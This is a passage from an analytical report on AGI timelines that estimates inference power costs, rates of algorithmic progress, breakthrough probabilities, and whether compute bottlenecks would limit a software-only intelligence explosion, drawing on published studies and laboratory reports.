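The hourly cost also gives a rough estimate of power use. A data center with 1 GW of server power costs about $8.5 billion a year, or $0.97 for each hour that 1 kW of servers runs. At that rate, an AI worker that costs $60 an hour needs about 62 kW of server power.

The table applies this ratio to four hourly costs. The third column is calculated assuming that AI uses 53 GW on average in 2030, as the IEA expects, and that all of this power runs AI workers. The last column is calculated assuming that an hour of AI work replaces an hour of human work and that a person works 2,000 hours a year.

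| Cost per hour | Power per AI worker | AI workers on 53 GW | Electricity to replace the hours of 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 310 kW | 170,000 | 62,000 TWh a year |
| $60 | 62 kW | 860,000 | 12,000 TWh |
| $7.60 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 7.8 kW | 6.8 million | 1,600 TWh |
| $1.50 (Kimi K2.6) | 1.5 kW | 34 million | 310 TWh |

A system at the $300 limit would count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but the world could run very few copies. Even at $60, replacing the working hours of 100 million people would take about three times the electricity the United States generated in 2023. At Claude's price, the same work would take more than the 950 TWh the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030.

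The lower rows probably overstate electricity use, because prices also cover profit and idle chips. A GB200 rack has the computing power of about 180 H100s, so it draws about 126 kW at Colossus 2's 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent. At Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens a second, a stream with short requests needs about 11 watts, roughly half as much as a human brain. A stream with the longest requests needs about 440 watts.

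Electricity would therefore not prevent mass use of an AGI as efficient as Kimi, but it could delay mass use for years if the AGI were as large as the model in the example run. Under the $220 estimate, one worker would draw about 230 kW in mid-2026. Four years of 40% annual efficiency gains would lower that to about 60 kW.

### What a shortage would delay

A shortage of inference capacity should delay the wide use of AGI much more than its first appearance. A laboratory that had just finished the example run would have enough chips to run about 180,000 copies, which is more than enough to pass Metaculus's tests. But under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, high running costs could delay AGI itself, by one to six years if the first system were ten times too expensive.

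A shortage of computing capacity could still delay the first AGI indirectly. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data need inference during training, so a shortage of memory bandwidth also slows training. A laboratory short of capacity can also earn more by using its chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for training the next model, although the revenue helps pay for more chips later. Using AI systems as researchers would further increase demand for the same chips.

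The time between the first AGI and wide use depends on how fast computing capacity and model efficiency grow. Going from 180,000 copies to 100 million requires a 560-fold increase. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and better chips account for a factor of 1.49, other improvements reduce the computation per copy by a factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. If capacity also grows 3.4-fold a year, reaching 100 million copies takes two to three years. If capacity grows only 1.5-fold a year and model efficiency 3.4-fold, it takes about four years. With the same capacity growth and no gain in model efficiency, it takes almost sixteen years.

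## How far better algorithms reduce the need for hardware

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they will improve 81-fold between 2026 and 2030. A training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would then match a run of about 1.6e31 FLOP with 2026 methods, which is more than the central estimate of what AGI needs. At 1.5-fold a year, the same 2030 run would match only 1e30 FLOP with 2026 methods, and at tenfold it would match 2e33. Published estimates of the yearly improvement span this whole range.

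### Measuring progress at a fixed level of ability

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute later models need to reach a fixed level of ability. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP to train. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a developer could have matched it in March 2026 with 7.8e23 FLOP, a 27th as much. Anything that reduces the compute needed counts, so "algorithmic" progress includes better training data.

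Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's error on text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test score, find the model that had reached it with the least training compute by each date, and fit a line to the results. Developers publish so little about their training compute that the line is often fitted to only a few models. Anson Ho gives an extreme case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that fivefold gain in a month compounds to a 240-million-fold improvement per year.

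Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical model instead. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama gave an average k of 0.168. Llama suited this comparison because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer relying on compute alone would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year to get the same gain.

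The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and twentyfold progress. With statistical error included, estimates range from a factor of 1 (no progress) to a factor of 50 a year.

### Why the estimates differ

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The paper covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and most other advances in post-training. The December 2025 estimate of sixfold a year uses benchmark scores, which reflect some of these later techniques.

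The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false, and accepts an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower. Estimates from benchmarks can err in the other direction, because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Ho's best guess is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for all of training tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. As a rough check, he compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train five years earlier but does far worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies only two- to fivefold a year.

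Other estimates are closer to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, and that an estimate based on the falling prices of open models came to about threefold. The price-based estimate gives limited support to Amodei's guess, because prices track the cost of running a model rather than training it.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

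The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up with an ability that one developer has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, looked at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the researcher drew a trend line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

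The individual trend lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3. A critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. When the researcher removed these models, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, which makes the median the safer figure. The researcher expected 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

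Catching up is faster partly because the follower can learn from the leader's model. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT. The first developer to build AGI will have no AGI to copy, so this kind of saving cannot reduce the cost of the first run by much, though it does affect how soon others follow. According to Fogelson and colleagues, makers of cheaper open models have often matched the leading proprietary ones in less than a year.

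| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | A 2e29 FLOP run in 2030, with 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's error on text | Pretraining, 2019–2026 | 2.5x | 8e30 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5–64x) | 1.6e31 |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6x (1–50x) | 2.6e32 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training | 10x (2–50x) | 2e33 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | Not applicable |

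A common mistake is to use a catch-up rate to forecast the frontier. At 20-fold a year, the 2030 run would be equivalent to 3e34 FLOP, which is above the top of the working range for AGI. But most of that gain would depend on copying a model that did not yet exist.

Threefold a year is a cautious central rate for algorithmic progress at the frontier, and recent evidence leans toward a faster one. A faster rate would also lower the starting point. If algorithms had improved sixfold a year since 2020 instead of threefold, converting the biological anchors to 2026 methods would lower each one by a further factor of 64.

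### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Describing algorithmic progress as an annual rate suggests that it comes from a steady flow of small inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by retraining models with and without the main inventions of 2012 to 2023.

Researchers began with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an older type of network, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

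That older type is the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted scaling laws. The transformer's error above the floor was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to compute raised to the power −0.067.

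Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale, by these figures nearly doubling each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this ratio to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and 352 at those of 2023. A transformer without its post-2017 improvements had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

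The other change that matters more at scale is the Chinchilla rebalancing. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that correcting this balance reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

Everything else they counted contributed another 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes make up 88% of the total and the transformer alone 72%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period, which works out to 2.5-fold a year. Much of the difference could come from better data, which the experiments did not test.

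The 2023 figure extrapolates from LSTM experiments that stopped at around 1e17 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match the experimental results. The two changes still made up most of the gain in every version they tried. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage.

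### How much is better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured error on a fixed set of text, which cannot reveal most of the benefit of training on better text. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, and his co-author Han tested the effect of data separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained different combinations of them with up to 1e19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold.

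These gains overlap too. Multiplied together, they come to 44-fold, but combining the newest design and dataset gave a saving of only about 15-fold over the 2019 pair, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suggest that the data gains may also shrink in larger models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their datasets were mostly better selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can filter a fixed supply of text only a limited number of times.

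Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) explains how better data can look like a better algorithm. The Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them. Part of the measured progress therefore comes from focusing training on skills people care about. This is real progress toward AGI as long as developers can produce suitable data for every skill AGI needs.

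### If hardware stops growing

If most algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger, better algorithms cannot fully replace hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in total over about a decade at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold hardware gain over ten years that they attribute to Moore's law.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at twofold. A developer whose compute had stopped growing would get none of the 63%, because all of it comes from using the same design at larger sizes.

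Suppose training runs reach 2e29 FLOP in mid-2030 and stay there, and AGI needs 50 times more with 2030 methods. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would close the gap in early 2034. Cunningham and colleagues summarize research by Gundlach and colleagues as showing algorithmic progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. At 1.5-fold a year, the gap would not close until about 2040.

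But the past record may reflect what developers were looking for. Laboratories whose budgets grew every year had good reason to favor methods that worked well in larger runs. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design went into making larger runs possible, for example by keeping them stable or within memory limits. If compute stopped growing, the same researchers might turn to methods that improve runs of a fixed size.

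There is some evidence against this more hopeful reading. University groups have always had small budgets and good reason to look for such methods, yet the gains at small scale were modest. Ho similarly argues that if large savings at fixed compute were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them. He also notes, though, that models improved a good deal in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the whole pattern as only weak evidence that past rates are a poor predictor of future ones.

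A forecast should therefore lower the rate of algorithmic progress when growth in compute slows, but not to zero. If compute stays flat, 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable assumption and threefold an optimistic one. The effect might be delayed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) projected that growth in compute would slow by around 2029 and AI progress perhaps two or three years later. Research might also slow because laboratories need chips to test their ideas.

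### Forecasters who expect a new method to be necessary

Cotra, Epoch AI, and Genewein and colleagues all model algorithmic progress as a smooth yearly gain. They assume that improved versions of present methods will reach AGI with enough effective compute. Some well-known researchers, such as the language-model skeptic Yann LeCun, reject that assumption. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right, a data center ten times larger would bring AGI closer only by helping researchers find the missing method.

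Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, takes a position between the two camps. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said AGI was about a decade away because models had several serious gaps, including an inability to keep learning after training. He considered these problems difficult but solvable. In his view, the delay comes mainly from the time research takes rather than a shortage of chips.

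Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, argues that current models lack something basic. One definition of intelligence is how little data a system needs to become competent in a new field. Patel doubts that models have improved much by this standard, and thinks developers have mainly given them wider and better data. If so, AI could keep improving at whatever developers collect data for and still fail at jobs that a person learns from a few weeks of experience.

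The pace of recent progress is evidence against the claim that present methods are near their limits. METR's 50% time horizon more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and the Mythos preview, in well under a year, although no developer announced a change as large as the move to transformers. But a system can do very well on METR's software tasks without being able to learn a job over several months. Whether present methods are near their limits is therefore unsettled, and a forecast needs to give both possibilities some probability.

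Breakthroughs can also be hard to see in the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues call reasoning models a paradigm shift, and cite an estimate that the first of them improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Yet extending a straight line through the capability scores up to September 2024, just as these models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's scores. Extrapolating a smooth trend can give good forecasts while breakthroughs keep arriving, but it cannot predict a period without them.

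### What a breakthrough would do to the hardware requirement

A new method that lowers the compute requirement could suddenly make a developer's existing hardware sufficient. The New Carlisle data center could perform 4.4e27 FLOP in 180 days. If AGI needs 1e30 FLOP with 2026 methods, that is about 1/230 of the requirement. A 352-fold gain, like the transformer's at 2023 compute levels, would cut the requirement to 2.8e27 FLOP, which the site could perform in about four months. If AGI needs 1e31 FLOP with 2026 methods, the developer would still need six or seven such sites to finish in 180 days after the same gain.

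A method that learned as efficiently as people do would have a much larger effect. On Carlsmith's central estimate, New Carlisle could do as much computation in about an hour as a brain does during a human upbringing. With such a method, hardware would hardly limit training, although collecting the right experience might still take time.

Most algorithmic breakthroughs take time to reduce the need for hardware. Researchers first have to notice the new method, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments. Developers then have to make it work in large training runs. GPT-4 came six years after the transformer. The method must also suit existing chips, which handle many parallel calculations well but long sequences of dependent steps poorly.

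### Putting a probability on a breakthrough

One approach is to count past breakthroughs and assume that they arrive at random at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one is then

1 − e^(−rate × years)

The transformer is the only change since 2012 that Gundlach and colleagues credit with a gain of 100-fold or more. At that rate of one in 14 years, the chance of another within ten years is 51%. But if a new method takes four years to scale up, researchers must find it within six years to affect AGI by 2036, and the chance of that is 35%.

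| Cases counted | Average rate | Found within 10 years | Found within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer and reasoning models, since 2012 | 2 in 14 years | 76% | 58% |
| Transformer only, since 2012 | 1 in 14 years | 51% | 35% |
| Transformer only, since the LSTM in 1997 | 1 in 29 years | 29% | 19% |
| Only a quarter of transformer-sized changes supply what is missing | 1 in 56 years | 16% | 10% |

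The third row assumes that nothing of comparable size happened between 1997 and 2012, a period that Gundlach and colleagues did not study. The last row is closest to what LeCun and Marcus have in mind. The transformer greatly reduced the compute needed to train language models, but LeCun and Marcus want a system that can do something current models cannot, and a similar reduction might not produce one. The quarter is a guess, because no past case shows how often a breakthrough in efficiency also adds a missing ability of this kind.

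One event in 14 years is weak evidence about the underlying rate. By the usual statistical test, it is compatible with a ten-year chance anywhere from 2% to 98%. Far more people are now looking for new methods than in 2017, with far more money, which should raise the rate, but they may already have found the easiest ones. A 10% to 35% chance of a useful breakthrough in time for 2036 is a reasonable starting estimate, though a forecaster could easily justify doubling or halving it.

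The trend of threefold yearly gains already includes past breakthroughs, so a forecaster who adds a separate chance of a new one counts breakthroughs twice. Without the transformer, the 3,360-fold total gain over 11 years falls to about 9.5-fold, or only 1.2-fold a year, before any gains from better data. A forecaster who models breakthroughs separately should therefore start from a much lower background rate.

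## Whether algorithmic research itself needs more hardware

The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section cover years when laboratories kept getting more chips. Those chips helped produce better algorithms, because researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments.

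If new algorithms have to be tested on large models, a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as training, and forecasts that treat algorithmic progress as independent of hardware are too optimistic. But if clever work can replace most experiments, AI systems that do research could keep improving their own algorithms on the chips laboratories already have. Such a software-only intelligence explosion would make most limits on chips and power matter much less.

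Suppose half the time on a research project goes on thinking and writing code, and half on waiting for experiments to finish. AI systems that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the pace. To go faster, they would have to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments.

### Elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It shows how far a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative price changes. Take a laboratory with ten chips per researcher, and suppose chips become half as expensive relative to salaries:

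- With an elasticity of 2, the laboratory moves to 40 chips per researcher, because chips can do much of what researchers did.
- With an elasticity of 1, it moves to 20, and the split of its budget stays the same.
- With an elasticity of 0, it stays at ten, because an extra chip is useless without a researcher to run it.

Two inputs are substitutes if their elasticity of substitution is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, even an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a fixed supply of the other. If researchers and computing hardware are complements, there would be a limit to how much research a million AI researchers could produce while sharing today's chips.

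### What four laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The baseline model treats research as a product of labor and raw computing power. Over the period, wages rose sharply relative to the price of compute, and research compute per employee rose even faster. Each 1% rise in relative wages went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee. This figure is the elasticity of substitution, and a value this high means that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

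Their alternative model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chips got cheaper, but the laboratories still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as a company does when it can't manage without an input. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

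The opposite results depend partly on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this keeps the number of large experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of that model's equation, so the result mostly reflects changes in headcount and is weak evidence about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

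The one-third figure also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute, or nine times as much as final training. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI counts all training that did not feed directly into a released model as experimental. The study leaves the elasticity unknown, but it identifies the main question of whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

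### The case that compute is a weaker limit

An earlier argument from Epoch AI borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, where the inputs are labor and machinery. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Both sides use the same formula:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), and today's compute, labor and speed are each set to 1. In the table, compute stays at today's level while research labor increases.

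| Elasticity (ρ) | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 4.9x | 5.6x | 6x |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 1 (0) | 32x | 1,000x | None |

Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. If they were right, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could not make algorithms improve even ten times faster, even though they could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every piece of software. He also points out that the economic estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers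 was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher in a company were as good as its best.

Davidson's objection about experiments bears directly on Whitfill and Wu's alternative model. If an algorithm needs half the compute for the same result, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Davidson also notes that for a decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. The world can therefore run fewer experiments close to that size than before, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed to match. This counts against the possible reply that only experiments close to that size matter.

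That is good evidence against a strict need for more large experiments, but it does not show that experiments can stop getting bigger. Large experiments grew in size even as they became fewer, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods of the past decade show their full benefit only in bigger runs. In a software-only explosion, the available compute would stay the same, so experiments could not keep growing in this way.

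Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean the limit binds only late in the process. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold gain is five years of growth, so the two sets of estimates are roughly consistent. However, both come from the same organisation, and Davidson and Houlden's odds apply only once AI has completely taken over AI research.

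### Why time horizons might grow in proportion to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take nearly the opposite position. They assume that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, and from this they derive a simple rule for METR's time horizons.

They start by assuming that a model's horizon depends only on its effective compute, meaning algorithmic efficiency (A) times training compute (C). If the horizon rises as a fixed power γ of effective compute, then

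growth of horizon = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

Growth here means the rate of change on a logarithmic scale, so that rates add when quantities multiply.

The next assumption concerns research. Algorithms improve faster with more experiment compute (E), but ideas may get harder to find as algorithms get better:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the two parts of this fraction must grow at the same pace. That requires β × growth of A = λ × growth of E, and so

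growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Finally, suppose training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate as total research compute. Substituting this into the equation for the horizon gives

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If horizons double every seven months and the growth rate of compute then halves, horizons will double every 14 months. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant is close to 1.

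Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the argument on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so the horizon should form a straight line against compute on logarithmic scales. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. With one slope for all 30 data points, compute explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. Correcting for an inefficient balance of parameters and data raised this to 95%. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

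This supports the assumption of a fixed power γ, but it does not test the assumption that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The result depends mostly on that second assumption, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. The proportional rule would also hold if researchers mattered and growth in their numbers slowed in step with growth in compute, but not if AI researchers became abundant while compute stood still.

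Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's reported spending plans to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They project that models will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach the higher standard later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For example, if the doubling time lengthens from seven months to 14, a milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives 56 months late.

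### How the proportional rule has held up

In METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, time horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold a year). With a constant near 1, the rule requires growth in research compute to have sped up by about the same amount.

The available figures suggest a smaller increase, if any. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022. If chip performance per dollar also improved 49% a year, the computing power bought with that spending grew about 5.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's capacity data imply growth of about fourfold a year for 2024 and 2025. These figures do not refute the rule, because none of them isolates research compute and a laboratory can shift chips from other work into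 research. But they make it more likely that something besides compute contributed, and reasoning models are an obvious candidate.

The 2033 date for a one-month horizon already looks too late. In spring 2026, the Mythos preview's horizon was at most 3.4 doublings short of a working month. Reaching a month only in 2033 would mean one doubling every two years. Even if growth had slowed that spring to half its long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, models would reach a month by about the end of 2029. A longer slowdown could still delay horizons well beyond a month, which matter more for AGI.

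### A tenfold cut in research compute

A 2026 calculation with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates that a company that lost 90% of its research compute would take about six times as long to get from one level of ability to another, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. This compares it with a company that keeps its compute, assuming that neither company's compute grows afterwards.

To get this result, the modelers had to change the usual formula for effective compute, which multiplies all the training compute a company has used by the quality of its current algorithms. Suppose a company has used 1e27 FLOP to train its best model and then loses 90% of its chips. Over the next year, its algorithms become three times better, and it uses another 1e26 FLOP. The usual formula gives 1.1e27 × 3, or 3.3e27, as if the new algorithms had improved computation that had already finished. This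 understates the effect of losing the chips, but reducing the accumulated compute tenfold would overstate it, because the company still has its trained model.

The revised formula weights each FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the company spends it. The same company then has 1e27 + 3 × 1e26, or 1.3e27, weighted FLOP. After the cut, progress drops tenfold at first, then partly recovers because better algorithms make the remaining compute more productive.

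Under these assumptions, the lasting slowdown works out at about

10^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))

where a measures how strongly research output depends on compute and b how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a = 0.5, a tenfold cut reduces research output directly by a factor of 3.2. If ideas never got harder, that would be the whole slowdown. With b = 1.25, it becomes six, because the company has less training compute and needs better algorithms to reach the same ability, and those algorithms are harder to find. As b grows very large, the slowdown approaches ten.

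A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies that halving research compute would slow progress about 1.7-fold. The modelers set the value corresponding to *a* by polling AI researchers, so the result depends more on informed opinion than on measurement. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that a company never has to retrain from scratch. Retraining would hurt the company with fewer chips far more.

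### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI research depends heavily on compute, an explosion is still possible if each improvement in AI adds enough to research. Analysts summarize this effect as the returns to research. With returns of 2, doubling research effort eventually makes algorithms four times as efficient; with returns of 1, it makes them twice as efficient. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, returns above 1 produce an explosion, while returns below 1 produce a burst of progress that fades.

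Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of the returns to research on language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. But compute takes about two thirds of research spending. If its importance matches that share and the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, adding labor alone gives only a third of the benefit of expanding both. The returns then fall to 0.63, and progress fades even without a fixed ceiling. With Davidson's equal weights, they would be 0.95. Much of the disagreement over the intelligence explosion is therefore about how much research depends on compute and how easily labor can replace it. Ho and Whitfill stress that the data are poor, partly because the estimates leave out ideas that laboratories take from academic research.

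Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in terms of capability. Progress accelerates without additional chips or staff if the product of these three quantities exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, which they set at about 1;
- the gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold, roughly 6.5 points;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.

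The last quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, short of the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

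The margin is narrower than it looks. If AI gave researchers almost no help over the first eight of those points, almost all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight, at about 19% a point. The threshold could also fall to about 7%, because using Ho's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress instead of threefold doubles the returns, unless research inputs have also grown faster than assumed. The calculation shows that a self-sustaining loop is not obviously under way, but it is too rough to show that one is far off.

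Tadepalli separates the range of research tasks AI can do from the cost of doing them. AI that can do every task still cannot do the work of many researchers if it is expensive to run, and people remain the bottleneck if cheap AI can do only some of the tasks. In his baseline, the range of tasks grows comfortably faster than an explosion requires. Efficiency barely grows fast enough, because each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient to run and an explosion needs it to at least double. When he varied the inputs across the range of published estimates, an explosion occurred in 49% of simulations.

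Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability. The model covers only whether there could be enough AI researchers, and leaves out the compute needed for training and for experiments to test their ideas. Limited experiment compute would lower the 49%.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that fast progress alone is not evidence of self-sustaining feedback. More chips can speed up research without making each gain produce a larger one. The time it takes to build a new model also limits growth. If a gain grows by half with each generation and a generation takes six months, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many AI systems a company runs as researchers.

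### What laboratories report about AI doing AI research

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day to its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

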